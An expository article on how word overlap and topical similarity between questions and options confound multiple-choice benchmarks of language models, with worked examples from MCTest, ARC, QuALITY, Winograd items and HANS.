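# Surface similarity between question and answer in multiple-choice tests of language models

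## How models answer multiple-choice questions, and what surface similarity means

A multiple-choice test gives a language model (a program trained to predict text) a question and a short list of candidate answers, exactly one of which counts as correct. The format is popular because marking takes no judgement, and many standard benchmarks for commonsense, science and general knowledge use it. The score is accuracy, the share of questions the model answers correctly. But a model can pick the right answer for reasons that have little to do with the knowledge being tested. For example, it can favour an answer that repeats some of the question's words or is about the same subject, whether or not that answer is right. "Surface similarity" covers both kinds of resemblance.

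*Understanding Prior Bias and Choice Paralysis in Transformer-based Language Representation Models* (Shen and Kejriwal, 2022) uses "prompt" for whatever the model receives before the answers, which may be a question, a passage, a goal or a pair of observations. The candidate answers are called options, and the wrong ones are called distractors. In one item from PIQA, a benchmark about everyday physical tasks, the prompt is the goal "Make an outdoor pillow". The correct option is to blow into a trash bag and tie it with a rubber band. The distractor is the same sentence with a tin can in place of the bag.

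### Three ways to get an answer

A language model has no built-in way to choose among options, so the tester has to turn its output into a choice. Testers usually do this in one of three ways, and the model's "confidence" in an option means something slightly different in each.

One is to train a classifier. Bisk, Zellers and colleagues (2020), in *PIQA*, did this with BERT and RoBERTa, two text-encoding models of 2018 and 2019, and with the first GPT. The model reads the goal together with one option and a special marker token. At the marker's position the last layer of the network produces a vector, a long list of numbers, and a further layer reduces that vector to a single score. The model then does the same for the other option, separately. A function called softmax turns the scores s₁ to sₙ into numbers that add up to 1:

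confidence in option i = exp(sᵢ) / (exp(s₁) + … + exp(sₙ))

Scores of 2 and 1 give confidences of 0.73 and 0.27, as do scores of 12 and 11, because the confidences depend only on the gap between the scores. Fine-tuning, which is further training on items from the benchmark, adjusts the network so that the right option tends to get the higher score. The confidences add up to 1 even when every option is absurd, so the classifier cannot answer "neither".

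The second way needs no extra training. A language model assigns a probability to any continuation of a text, so the tester can append each option to the prompt in turn and compare their probabilities. Qian, Samuel and colleagues (2026), in *How to Evaluate When You Don't Know How to Evaluate?*, call this the cloze formulation. An option's score is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens (words or pieces of words), each conditioned on the prompt and the tokens before it.

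These raw scores are known to favor short options, because every additional token lowers the sum, and strings that are common whatever the prompt. Robinson, Rytting and Wingate (2022), in *Leveraging Large Language Models for Multiple Choice Question Answering*, give the example of a question about which quotation comes from *Macbeth*. The real line may score lower than a wrong option because Shakespeare's wording is improbable English. Testers correct for length by dividing the score by the number of tokens or characters, and for commonness by subtracting the option's log-probability without the prompt. The second correction is known as PMI (pointwise mutual information).

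Computing confidence takes an extra step here because the model also gives some probability to strings that are not among the options. *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy* (Wiegreffe, Finlayson and colleagues, 2023) illustrates this with a person who wants to submerge themselves in water and a choice between a whirlpool bath and a puddle. Suppose the model gives the bath 0.55 and the puddle 0.35. The remaining 0.10 goes to other strings, such as "bathtub". Applying softmax to the two options' log-probabilities is the same as dividing each probability by their total, 0.90, which gives confidences of 0.61 and 0.39.

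The third way is to list the options in the text as A, B, C and so on, and ask for the letter. The model can now compare the options with one another, and because the reply is only a letter, an option's wording no longer affects how probable the reply is as English text. Confidence is the probability of each letter, again rescaled to add up to 1. However, the model must match each letter to its option. Robinson and colleagues gave GPT-3 a question with the options pizza, lollipop and French beans, in that order, and it answered A. When they reversed the order, it still answered A, which now meant French beans. On OpenBookQA, a set of elementary science questions, GPT-3 scored 41.4% by letter and 57.4% with the best of the text-probability methods. Codex, a version of GPT-3 with further training on code, did better by letter, scoring 83.0% against 65.6%.

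GPT-3 dates from 2020 and Codex from 2021, but the pattern has held up reasonably well. Qian and colleagues still prefer the cloze formulation for models with 2 billion parameters, which are small by current standards, and find that answering by letter becomes increasingly competitive in larger models. *Measurement Artifacts in Trustworthiness Evaluations of Quantized Small Language Models* (2026) describes both protocols as common.

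Commercial models often do not give testers any probabilities. *The CompMath-MCQ Dataset* (2026), a collection of advanced mathematics questions, ranks options by log-likelihood for open models but falls back on generated text for closed ones. In *BenchMarker*, Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues (2026) compared the accuracy of ten models, including GPT-5 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet. They asked all ten to name the chosen option in a written reply because they considered first-token probabilities brittle. Such a reply shows which option the model chose but not how confident it was.

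The scoring method can make a large difference to the results. *Predictions from language models for multiple-choice tasks are not robust under variation* (2024) compares scoring the option's text with scoring its label, under several corrections, and finds that predictions are sensitive to the choice of method. Qian and colleagues ranked six Norwegian models under two complete evaluation setups and got largely opposite orders (a rank correlation of −0.6, where −1 would be an exact reversal). The setups also differed in how they averaged and rescaled scores, so the disagreement can't be attributed to the scoring method alone.

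### Shared words, shared subject, and cues in the options alone

The simplest measure of resemblance counts words. Shinoda, Sugawara and Aizawa (2022), in *Which Shortcut Solution Do Question Answering Models Prefer to Learn?*, define lexical overlap as

overlap = (words common to the option and the prompt) / (words in the option)

The matching strategy is to pick the option with the highest overlap. This is a shortcut, meaning a rule that gets many items right without the ability the test is meant to measure.

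Counting shared words can overstate similarity by including words that carry almost no meaning. When Shen and Kejriwal compared prompts with options in four commonsense benchmarks, most of the shared words were stopwords such as "the" and "to". Counting can also understate similarity by missing resemblances that any reader would notice. NBME, the American board that writes medical licensing exams, warns its question writers about "clang clues", where the right answer echoes the question. In its example, a patient experiences the world as "unreal" and the correct answer is "derealization". These would not count as overlap because they are different words, and neither would "bone" in a question about bone pain and an answer that begins with "osteo-".

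Topical relatedness is closeness of subject, with or without shared words. The usual way to measure it is to have a network convert each text into an embedding, a vector placed so that texts with similar meanings point in similar directions, and then to take the cosine of the angle between the two vectors A and B:

cosine similarity = (A · B) / (‖A‖ ‖B‖)

Cosine similarity is calculated by multiplying two vectors entry by entry, adding up the products, and dividing the sum by the product of the vectors' lengths. The value can range from −1 to 1, but according to *Focusing on Students, not Machines* (2025), in practice it falls between 0 for unrelated texts and 1 for texts that mean nearly the same, and it tracks meaning only if the embedding model was trained with cosine in mind. Shen and Kejriwal used the cosine between RoBERTa sentence embeddings to find distractors that would be hard to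 tell from the right answer.

Texts that share words usually share a subject, but not always. A question about the bank of a river shares a word with an answer about a savings bank but is on a different subject, while "heart attack" and "cardiologist" are on related subjects and have no words in common. *What Makes Sentences Semantically Related* (2021) reports a correlation of 0.57 between word overlap and the relatedness of 5,500 sentence pairs, only slightly below the 0.61 for the cosine of averaged word embeddings. Cosine similarity also partly reflects word overlap. *Investigating Idiomaticity in Word Representations* (2024) found a moderate to strong correlation between the two in English and Portuguese sentences. A high cosine between a prompt and an option therefore does not establish that the model producing it has picked up anything beyond repeated words.

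Other cues are in the options alone. NBME lists several that help a "testwise" student, such as a right answer that is the longest option or distractors that contain words like "never". Shinoda and colleagues looked for single words associated with the correct label in RACE, a reading-comprehension dataset, and found the strongest association for "and". Balepur and colleagues describe an item whose options are styrofoam plates, motor oil, medicine and a soda can. A model could pick the can because it is the only drink, without knowing that the question is about recycling. Patterns like these are annotation artifacts if the dataset's writers introduced them by accident.

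Cues in the options themselves, such as length, don't depend on the prompt, though people often discuss them together with overlap. The longest option is still the longest without the prompt, but overlap and relatedness can't be measured because there is nothing to compare the option with. A choices-only test, which withholds the prompt, can therefore reveal cues in the options but can't measure surface similarity.

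### One item by hand

In the aNLI benchmark, a model is given two observations and must pick the more likely explanation of what happened between them. In one item, the observations are "Dotty was being very grumpy" and "She felt much better afterwards". The options are "Dotty ate something bad" and "Dotty call [sic] some close friends to chat", and the second is correct.

Bhagavatula, Le Bras and colleagues (2019), in *Abductive Commonsense Reasoning*, the paper that introduced aNLI, write the task as choosing the hypothesis h that is most probable given the observations O₁ and O₂. By Bayes' rule,

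P(h | O₁, O₂) ∝ P(O₂ | h, O₁) × P(h | O₁)

The first factor makes eating something bad an unlikely answer, because people do not usually feel much better afterwards. The second factor need not be small, since a grumpy person may well eat something bad. For calling friends, neither factor is small.

The overlap rule uses none of this reasoning. Each option shares only the word "Dotty" with the prompt, so the rule's choice depends entirely on the options' lengths. The first option has four words and the second has seven, so their overlaps are 1/4 and 1/7, and the rule picks the wrong one. Without the name, both overlaps would be zero and the rule couldn't choose between the options.

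Length matters in the same way when a tester compares text probabilities. The log-probabilities in this table are invented to show the arithmetic, but everything else follows from the item.

| | "Dotty ate something bad" | "Dotty call some close friends to chat" |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Words shared with the prompt | 1 of 4 | 1 of 7 |
| Lexical overlap | 0.25 | 0.14 |
| Log-probability of the text (invented) | −18 | −26 |
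| Confidence from the raw sums | 0.9997 | 0.0003 |
| Log-probability per character | −0.78 | −0.70 |
| Confidence from the per-character scores | 0.48 | 0.52 |

With raw sums, the model looks almost certain of the wrong answer. Dividing each sum by the number of characters in its answer (23 and 37) makes the same model appear to slightly prefer the right one. A reported confidence is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how the scores were normalised.

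The slip in "call" also makes the correct option less probable as English under any prompt, so it is a cue in the options alone, and it favours the wrong answer. Relatedness is harder to judge. "Bad" is closely related to "grumpy", and friends and chatting are closely related to feeling better, so cosine similarity could plausibly favour either option depending on the embedding model.

### Why similarity is a confound

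A confound is a factor other than the ability being tested that also affects the score. Random noise affects scores too, but in both directions, and its effect shrinks as the test grows. On 1,000 items, chance typically shifts a score near 80% by a little over one percentage point. The effect of similarity doesn't shrink, because it depends on how closely the benchmark's right and wrong answers resemble its prompts, and adding more items written the same way doesn't change that.

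The option most similar to the question can be right or wrong. Following word overlap leads a model to the wrong answer on the Dotty item. It helps on an item that Balepur and colleagues use to illustrate a writing flaw, where you return to work in the morning and "leave work" in the evening, because the correct answer repeats "work" from the prompt. The rubric they apply forbids such repetition in the correct answer but not in distractors, which makes sense if the worry is students who guess well. NBME likewise separates flaws that give the answer away from flaws that make an item hard for irrelevant reasons. For a model that relies on similarity, word overlap can have either effect, depending on which option resembles the question.

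Suppose two models take a test with two options per question. Model A knows the answer to 60% of the items and guesses at random on the rest, so it scores 80% regardless of surface similarity. Model B knows 55% and otherwise picks the option that looks more like the prompt. If the right answer is the more similar option in 70% of the items, and this is unrelated to which items the model knows, Model B scores 0.55 + 0.45 × 0.70, or 86.5%, and beats Model A despite knowing less. If the right answer is the more similar option in only 30% of the items, Model B scores 68.5%, which is 18 points lower with the same knowledge.

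## Tests that can be passed by matching words

How much a model like Model B gains or loses depends on how often the right answer is also the option that most resembles the prompt. A tester can estimate this for a real benchmark by running a program that only matches words and comparing its score with the score expected from guessing. Researchers have done this for several well-known tests, with scores ranging from more than twice the guessing rate to almost zero.

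### A reading test about fictional stories

*MCTest* (Richardson, Burges and Renshaw, 2013) contains 660 short stories written by crowd workers, each with four questions and four options per question. The workers had to use words that a seven-year-old would know. Because the stories are fiction, a program can't look up the answers anywhere else.

The simplest of their baseline programs is called the sliding window. It scores each option as follows:

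1. Put the words of the question and the words of the option into one set, S.
2. Give every word in the story the weight log(1 + 1/c), where c is the number of times it occurs in the story. A word that occurs once gets 0.69, and a word that occurs eight times gets 0.12.
3. Slide a window along the story that is as many words long as S has members. At each position, add up the weights of the words in the window that belong to S.
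4. Take the highest total as the option's score.

The program then picks the option with the highest score. In one story, a turtle named James went to a grocery store and "pulled all the pudding off the shelves". One question is what he pulled off the shelves, and the options are pudding, fries, food and splinters. All four options get their best total from the same stretch of text, because most of the matching words come from the question. "Pudding" is the only option that also appears there, so it scores highest, by 0.69.

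Another question asks what James did after he ordered the fries. According to the story he didn't pay and headed home. Working through the steps by hand, with "didn't" treated as one word, gives these scores:

| Option | Score |
| --- | --- |
| went to the grocery store | 2.7 |
| went home without paying (correct) | 2.2 |
| ate them | 1.6 |
| made up his mind to be a better turtle | 5.0 |

The program picks the last option, which repeats the end of the story word for word, while the correct answer is mostly a paraphrase. An option's length also affects its score, because a longer option gets a longer window and the program, unlike the overlap formula, doesn't divide by the number of words.

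A second program subtracts a penalty from the window score if the question's words and the option's words are far apart in the story. The researchers also tried an entailment system, which turns each question and option into a statement and estimates whether the story implies it.

| Percent correct | MC160 test (240 questions) | MC500 test (600 questions) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Guessing | 25 | 25 |
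| Sliding window | 55.83 | 51.50 |
| Sliding window with distance penalty | 66.25 | 56.67 |
| Entailment system | 59.79 | 53.52 |

The collection has two parts, MC160 and MC500, with 160 and 500 stories respectively. Crowd workers answered about 97% of the questions correctly, well above the baselines. Yet a system built to detect what a text implies did worse than word matching with the distance penalty.

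On their results page, *Machine Comprehension Test (MCTest)*, the researchers corrected the published description of the distance penalty, which should average over the question's words instead of taking the smallest distance. With that fix, partial credit for ties and a retuned penalty weight, the second program scores 68.02% on MC160 and 59.93% on MC500. The page also lists a more elaborate word-matching method from 2015, by Smith, Greco and colleagues, which scores 74.27% and 65.96%. The best systems on the list, from 2015 and 2016, score 75.27% and 71.00%. After three years of work on syntax, meaning and neural networks, the best system on MC160 scored only one percentage point higher than the word-matching method.

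Richardson and colleagues had tried to prevent this by telling workers to use words from the story in the wrong answers and to make at least two questions per story depend on more than one sentence. The second rule helped on MC160, where the program with the distance penalty scored 75.89% on single-sentence questions and 57.81% on the others. On MC500 the difference was only about one point (57.35% against 56.10%).

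MC500 added an automatic check that MC160 lacked. If the correct answer appeared in the story, at least two of the wrong answers had to appear too. An answer counted as appearing if the story contained at least half of its words, ignoring stopwords. The programs scored lower on MC500 than on MC160, but it's hard to say how much of the drop came from this check. The researchers had tuned the programs on MC160, and they suspected that the MC500 questions were harder in general, since people also did slightly worse on them.

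### Science questions that two simple programs got wrong

The Allen Institute for AI built ARC from 7,787 science questions in exams for American schoolchildren in grades 3 to 9. In *Think you have Solved Question Answering?*, Clark, Cowhey and colleagues (2018) point out that exam boards write for people, so simple programs can answer a large part of such tests. They used two of these programs to divide the questions into an Easy Set and a Challenge Set.

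The retrieval solver looks for a sentence that states the answer. It appends each option to the question and sends the result to a search engine that covers 280 gigabytes of web text. The option's score is the highest search engine score among sentences that share at least one non-stopword with the question and at least one with the option. For the question "Which property of air does a barometer measure?", the search finds "Air pressure is measured with a barometer", and the solver correctly picks "pressure".

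The co-occurrence solver never looks for a whole statement. It measures how strongly the words of the question go with the words of the option, using PMI, calculated here from word counts and not from a language model's probabilities:

PMI(x, y) = log [ p(x, y) / (p(x) p(y)) ]

Here p(x, y) is the probability that x and y occur within ten words of each other in the same web text, and p(x) p(y) is what that probability would be if the two were independent. Suppose, with invented figures, that "barometer" has a probability of one in a million, "pressure" one in ten thousand, and the pair one in two million. If the words were independent, the pair's probability would be one in ten billion, so the pair is 5,000 times as common as expected, and its PMI is log 5,000, or about 8.5. The solver calculates the PMI for every pairing of a word or short phrase from the question with one from the option,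 and averages the results.

"Pressure" shares no words with the barometer question, so the overlap rule would give it a score of zero. The co-occurrence solver measures topical relatedness instead. It is debatable whether its success here counts as a shortcut, because a strong link between barometers and pressure is close to the fact that the question tests.

Word co-occurrence is less useful for a question about which property of a mineral "can be determined just by looking at it". The options are luster (the correct answer), mass, weight and hardness. Web pages that mention minerals also mention hardness and mass unusually often, so the co-occurrence solver gets the question wrong. The retrieval solver also fails, because no sentence in the collection resembles the correct statement.

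Clark and colleagues put a question in the Challenge Set only if both solvers got it wrong. That left 2,590 questions, with the other 5,197 in the Easy Set. The results on the test portions look like this:

| Percent correct | Challenge | Easy | Both sets together |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Guessing | 25.02 | 25.02 | 25.02 |
| Retrieval solver | 1.02 | 74.48 | 50.2 |
| Co-occurrence solver | 2.03 | 77.82 | 52.8 |
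| Retrieval solver with a different text collection | 20.26 | 62.55 | 48.6 |

The last column averages each solver's two scores, weighted by the number of test questions in each set (1,172 and 2,376). Before the split, either solver alone would have answered about half of the questions correctly. The Challenge scores are near zero because of how the set was made, but not exactly zero because a solver gets partial credit when the right answer ties for first place.

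Two-thirds of the questions ended up in the Easy Set, but the two solvers must have answered some of these correctly by chance. If two programs guessed independently among four options, at least one would be right on about 44% of the questions. The "Challenge" label means that a question was hard for these two solvers, and it has little to do with difficulty for children. Eighth-grade questions make up 41.4% of the Challenge Set and 41.2% of the Easy Set, and the other grades are similarly balanced.

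Because of how the Challenge questions were selected, the option most closely associated with the question is nearly always wrong, at least by the solver's own measure, so a model that relied on the same associations would score below chance. The retrieval solver shows some of this effect even on a different collection of 14 million science sentences, where its score of 20.26% is still below chance. Clark and colleagues suspect that both collections lead it to some of the same distractors.

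None of the other systems they tried did significantly better than guessing on the Challenge Set, including two neural models that had done well on other benchmarks. Nearly all the systems began by retrieving sentences in a similar way, so this result is weaker evidence about those models than it seems. Missing knowledge was probably not the main problem, because Clark and colleagues found relevant knowledge in the science sentences for about 95% of a sample of Challenge questions. Boratko, Padigela and colleagues (2018), in *A Systematic Classification of Knowledge, Reasoning, and Context within the ARC Dataset*, likewise found that simple retrieval returned irrelevant sentences even though the same collection often contained enough to support the answer. The design of OpenBookQA, the science benchmark on which GPT-3 struggled to answer by letter, also guarantees that the retrieval solver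 fails, according to *Can a Suit of Armor Conduct Electricity?* (2018).

Solvers soon began to do well on the Challenge Set. Clark, Etzioni and colleagues (2019), in *From 'F' to 'A' on the N.Y. Regents Science Exams*, combined eight solvers in a system called Aristo. It scored 91.6% on the multiple-choice, diagram-free part of New York's eighth-grade exam. The eight included both of the old solvers, but solvers built on BERT and RoBERTa contributed most of the performance, including on the Challenge questions. Researchers still use the Challenge Set as a reasoning test, for example in *Benchmarking EngGPT2-16B-A3B against Comparable Italian and International Open-source LLMs* (2026).

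### When every option overlaps

QuALITY is a reading test with 6,737 four-option questions on articles that average about 5,000 tokens. Pang, Parrish and colleagues (2021) tried the overlap rule on it, comparing each option with the whole article. The rule scored 26.6%, barely above the 25% expected from guessing.

Correct options overlap completely with the article more often than wrong options do, but at least one wrong option for the same question often overlaps completely too. This is probably because an article of several thousand words contains most of the ordinary vocabulary that a question writer would use in any option, right or wrong. The overlap count is therefore weak evidence of which option the article supports.

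The 26.6% applies only to overlap with the whole article, and a program that looks for a good match in one passage, as the sliding window does, might do better. Tests of people offer some evidence for this. Pang and colleagues gave annotators 45 seconds per question and encouraged them to skim and search for keywords. The annotators answered 48.2% of questions correctly overall, rising from 39.5% in the first round to 58.4% in the last, probably because they got better at searching. This shows that people can find many of the answers without reading the whole article, though they do some reading as they search, so they aren't only matching words. The researchers labelled a question "hard" if most of the timed annotators got it wrong, which was true of half the dataset.

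### Word association in Winograd items

The Winograd Schema Challenge is a set of 273 short texts, each with a pronoun that could refer to either of two things. One item is "The delivery truck zoomed by the school bus because it was going so fast", and the model must work out that "it" is the truck. The designers wanted items that word statistics couldn't solve. Word association doesn't help much here because trucks and school buses both go fast sometimes, but it would help if the sentence had a race car instead of the truck.

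*WinoGrande* (Sakaguchi, Le Bras and colleagues, 2019) illustrates the problem with "The lions ate the zebras because they are predators". "Predators" goes with "lions" far more often than with "zebras", so a program can work out what "they" refers to without taking in who ate whom. It would give the same answer if the sentence said that the zebras ate the lions. This example comes from a related collection by Rahman and Ng (2012), but the original Winograd Schema Challenge has similar items. In one, a tree crashes through the roof of a house and the speaker has to get "it" repaired, which a program can match to the roof because people repair roofs more often than trees.

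Sakaguchi and colleagues report that word association solves 13.5% of the Winograd items. *How Reasonable are Common-Sense Reasoning Tasks* (Trichelair, Emami and colleagues, 2018) is the source of the figure. Trichelair and colleagues showed three annotators only the two candidate answers and the clause with the pronoun. They counted an item as associative if all three annotators saw a strong link between the clause and one candidate and no such link for the other. 37 items met this definition. The annotators disagreed on another 42, so a looser definition would give a higher share.

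Language models of the time did much better on the associative items. The largest version of GPT-2 that Trichelair and colleagues tested, with 774 million parameters, got 91.9% of them right under its better scoring method, against 65.7% of the rest. Guessing would give 50%. Because there were so few associative items, leaving them out lowers the model's overall score only modestly, from 69.2% to 65.7%. A combination of ten older language models fell from 61.5% to 56.8%, losing 4.7 of the 11.5 points by which it had beaten guessing.

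WinoGrande is a much larger set of items in the same style, and Sakaguchi and colleagues screened it for word association from the start. Three crowd workers checked that each question was correct and unambiguous, and that the words around the pronoun did not give the answer away. About 53,000 of 77,000 questions passed all three checks. The researchers then filtered the set again with a trained neural model, because people can miss patterns that only show up across many items.

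### People match words too

Exam writers dealt with this problem long before language models existed. Like the medical examiners, NCCPA (2021), which certifies physician assistants in the United States, warns about "clang clues", also called clang associations. NCCPA suggests putting the repeated word in more than one option so that it no longer hints at the correct one. The MC500 check similarly leaves the overlap in place but stops it from singling out the right answer.

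Researchers in language testing have looked for signs that words repeated from the passage draw people toward an option, whether it is the right answer or a distractor. In *Does the text matter in a multiple choice test of comprehension?*, Freedle and Kostin distinguish features of the passage, features of the question and its options, and "text-by-item overlap", which requires comparing the passage with the question and options. One hypothesis they describe is that people tend to choose the option with more words from the passage.

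Freedle and Kostin (1996), in *The Prediction of TOEFL Listening Comprehension Item Difficulty for Minitalk Passages*, used such features to predict the difficulty of 337 listening questions from TOEFL, a test of English for non-native speakers. Questions about the gist of a talk were harder when the distractors shared words with the first 20 words of the talk. This is a correlation across existing questions, so the harder ones may also have differed in other ways.

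In listening tests, test-takers can often read the options before the recording starts and then listen for words from them. O'Grady (2024) notes that research has found that removing this preview directly affects scores. Researchers suspect that the preview encourages lexical matching, but O'Grady considers this a hypothesis and argues that confirming it would require accounts from test-takers.

### Calculating a benchmark's exposure

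Overlap helps only if the right and wrong options differ in it. If every option repeats the same three words from the question, a program that counts shared words has nothing to go on, however high the counts are. What matters for an item is the margin:

margin = overlap of the correct option − highest overlap among the distractors

The overlap rule gets the item right if the margin is positive and wrong if it is negative. A margin of zero is a tie, which the rule breaks by guessing. For the Dotty item in the last section, the margin is 1/7 − 1/4, or about −0.11.

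The rule's accuracy on a benchmark is therefore the share of items with a positive margin plus the share that are ties it guesses correctly. Subtracting the guessing rate from this accuracy gives a simple measure of how much word matching helps on the benchmark. The difference is about 27 points for the sliding window on MC500 and less than 2 for whole-article overlap on QuALITY. It is −23 for the co-occurrence solver on ARC's Challenge Set, where this kind of matching does worse than guessing.

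The calculation needs only the prompts, options and answer key, so a benchmark's makers can do it before testing any model. The result depends on the measure, so a benchmark that looks safe by one measure should be checked with others. Replacing the text collection behind the ARC retrieval solver, for example, raised its Challenge score from 1% to 20% on the same questions.

A test can also have an exposure of zero when overlap clearly favors one option or another on every item. Suppose the margin is positive on a quarter of the items in a four-option test and negative on the rest. The overlap rule scores 25%, the same as guessing, but a model that relies on overlap will get some answers right and others wrong for reasons unrelated to its knowledge. A tester can see this from the individual margins but not from the average. The tester can also use the margins to report accuracy separately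 for items where overlap favors the right answer and items where it favors a wrong one, much as Trichelair and colleagues separated the associative Winograd items from the rest.

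## Why models come to favour options that resemble the question

A benchmark's exposure measures how much a model could gain by matching words, but not whether models do so. A model can learn to match words from training items in which the right answer usually shares the most words with the question, or from related tasks in which sentences with the same words usually agree. Even without such training, a model may favour a similar option when the tester scores options by their probability, because text that repeats the prompt tends to be more probable.

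### Training on items that overlap can solve

A real training set usually contains several cues at once, so it is hard to tell which of them a model has learned. Shinoda and colleagues therefore fine-tuned BERT and RoBERTa on items that two different shortcuts would both solve, then tested them on items where only one of the shortcuts worked. One shortcut was to pick the option with the highest overlap with the passage and question. The other was to look for a word that appears disproportionately often in correct options ("and" in RACE, "a" in the logical-reasoning dataset ReClor). A model that does better on the items that only overlap can solve has relied more on overlap.

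On both datasets, both models did better on the overlap items early in training but better on the tell-tale-word items by the end. All the language models discussed here are transformers, a type of network that uses a mechanism called attention to compare the tokens of a text with one another. Shinoda and colleagues suggest that a transformer may be able to notice repeated words from the start, whereas a model needs hundreds of training steps to gather evidence that a particular word matters. This explanation is plausible, but the experiment didn't test it.

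The models relied on a tell-tale word instead of overlap when both cues worked on every training item. This doesn't mean that models stop using overlap in datasets without a good tell-tale word.

The researchers also measured how easy each shortcut is to learn, using description length. Suppose two people have the same questions, and one wants to send the other the answer key in as few bits as possible. If both use the same model to predict the answers, an answer to which the model gives probability p costs −log₂ p bits, so predictable answers are cheap. The calculation goes like this:

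1. Divide the training items into portions, the first containing 0.1% of them and the last containing half.
2. Charge the first portion at the guessing rate, which is 2 bits per item with four options.
3. Train a new model on all the portions so far, use it to predict the next portion, and add up the cost of the answers.
4. Repeat until the items run out. The total is the description length.

If the model picks up a shortcut after a few items, the remaining answers take few bits to encode. The last column of this table shows the total number of bits needed when the model guesses throughout, at 2 bits per item.

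| Description length in kilobits | Only the tell-tale word works | Only overlap works | Guessing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| RACE (3,000 items), BERT | 0.52 | 4.16 | 6.0 |
| RACE (3,000 items), RoBERTa | 0.41 | 3.55 | 6.0 |
| ReClor (300 items), BERT | 0.33 | 0.55 | 0.6 |
| ReClor (300 items), RoBERTa | 0.28 | 0.52 | 0.6 |

For BERT on RACE, encoding an answer takes about 0.17 bits on average when the tell-tale word identifies the correct option and 1.39 bits when overlap does. Overlap is therefore much harder to learn, though using it still takes almost a third fewer bits than guessing. On ReClor it saves very few bits, perhaps because 300 items are too few to learn from.

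In a third experiment, Shinoda and colleagues trained BERT on 4,000 RACE items and varied the share of counterexamples, which are items where the shortcut gives the wrong answer. They then compared the model's accuracy on test items where the shortcut works and on items where it fails. With no counterexamples in training, the gap was large. It closed when counterexamples made up 80% of the training set for the tell-tale-word shortcut and 90% for the overlap shortcut.

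These shares are less extreme than they look, because most items are counterexamples even when a cue is useless. In a four-option test where overlap is unrelated to correctness, the option with the most overlap is wrong about 75% of the time. But 0.9 is still well above 0.75, so BERT needed training items in which high overlap made an option less likely to be correct.

One possible reason is that BERT starts out favouring answers that share words with the passage. Another is that items whose right answer repeats words from the passage are easier for any reader. If so, equal accuracy on the two groups wouldn't mean that BERT had stopped matching words. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

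Word overlap can also favour one answer while tell-tale words favour another. In *Less Learn Shortcut*, Du, Yan and colleagues (2022) studied models that decide whether two Chinese questions mean the same thing. The models learned items with tell-tale words faster than other items. On one test set, though, words associated with "different" did not seem to make the models more likely to choose that answer. The effect appeared only in pairs with nearly identical wording, and it was largest for the closest pairs. Du and colleagues think that word overlap had been masking it.

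### Sentence pairs with the same words

In natural language inference, a model reads two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and decides whether the premise implies the hypothesis. A multiple-choice classifier does something similar when it reads a prompt with one option and scores how well they fit. Shinoda and colleagues chose their two shortcuts because inference models were known to use similar ones.

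The best-known evidence on word overlap comes from HANS, a test that McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) introduced in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*. One example pairs the premise "The doctor was paid by the actor" with the hypothesis "The doctor paid the actor". Every word of the hypothesis is in the premise, so a model that relies on word overlap will wrongly answer that the premise implies the hypothesis.

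McCoy and colleagues had reason to expect this mistake. MNLI, a standard training set of 392,702 sentence pairs, has 2,158 pairs in which the premise contains every word of the hypothesis and implies it. Only 261 pairs have the same overlap but a premise that doesn't imply the hypothesis. In 133 of these, the premise has a negation that the hypothesis lacks, as in "I don't care" and "I care". A model can account for those 133 by learning a separate rule about negation, and still treat overlap as a sign of implication everywhere else.

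HANS covers three versions of the overlap rule:

- The premise implies any sentence made up of its words.
- The premise implies any unbroken run of its words. This fails for "The doctor near the actor danced" and "The actor danced".
- The premise implies any complete clause or phrase inside it. This fails for "If the artist slept, the actor ran" and "The artist slept".

The researchers wrote ten sentence templates for each version, five where the rule gives the right answer and five where it doesn't, and generated 1,000 pairs from each template. They chose the vocabulary so that every sentence would be plausible. Otherwise a model could reject "The book read the student" just because books can't read.

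BERT, fine-tuned on MNLI, scored 84% on MNLI's test set. On the HANS pairs for the first version of the rule, it scored 95% where overlap gives the right answer and 16% where it gives the wrong one, against 50% for guessing. Three older types of model scored 1% or 2% on the pairs where overlap gives the wrong answer. BERT did worst, getting none right, when the subject and object had swapped places, as in "The senators mentioned the artist" and "The artist mentioned the senators".

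Crowd workers also found HANS hard, averaging 76%. But they scored about the same whether the premise implied the hypothesis (75%) or not (77%), so their mistakes don't look like the result of matching words. Three linguists averaged 97%.

BERT could probably have done better, since other research had found that it can distinguish subjects from objects. When McCoy and colleagues added 30,000 HANS-like pairs to the training data, BERT scored 100% (rounded) on every part of HANS. But it didn't always improve on sentence types that they had left out of the added data. In one such test, it scored 0% on passive sentences where the premise implies the hypothesis, probably because the added data still included passives where it doesn't.

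Ordinary fine-tuning still leaves BERT relying on word overlap. *UNMASK* (2026), which presents a method for finding and countering shortcuts, reports that BERT fine-tuned without any such method scores 9.5% on the HANS pairs where overlap misleads. The method raises this score to 54.3%, though results vary widely between training runs, and lowers the MNLI score by about one point.

HANS shows that a model of this kind can learn the overlap rule from data in which the rule usually works, and that a high score on the ordinary test set can hide this. McCoy and colleagues tested only sentence pairs, so their results don't show that models also apply the rule to multiple-choice questions.

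### Larger models and longer training

BERT's low HANS scores turned out to depend on its size and on how long the researchers had trained it. Bandel, Goldberg and Elazar (2022), in *Lexical Generalization Improves with Larger Models and Longer Training*, measured reliance on overlap with what they call the HEUR score:

HEUR = accuracy where overlap gives the right answer − accuracy where it gives the wrong answer

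A model that always follows overlap has a HEUR of 100, and one that is equally accurate on both groups has a HEUR of 0. Two sizes of BERT and RoBERTa were fine-tuned on MNLI and tested on the HANS pairs for the first version of the rule. Each figure is the median of six runs.

| Model | Passes through the training data | Overlap right (%) | Overlap wrong (%) | HEUR |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
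| BERT-base | 1 | 97.3 | 3.6 | 93.7 |
| BERT-base | 6 | 62.0 | 43.5 | 18.5 |
| BERT-large | 1 | 91.1 | 27.6 | 63.5 |
| BERT-large | 6 | 82.6 | 68.0 | 14.6 |
| RoBERTa-base | 1 | 99.4 | 9.7 | 89.7 |
| RoBERTa-base | 6 | 98.0 | 76.8 | 21.2 |
| RoBERTa-large | 1 | 99.8 | 81.4 | 18.4 |
| RoBERTa-large | 6 | 99.6 | 92.4 | 4.2 |

HEUR fell as models grew larger and trained for longer, while accuracy on MNLI's validation items barely changed. For BERT-large, that accuracy rose by only about one point between the first and sixth passes through the training data.

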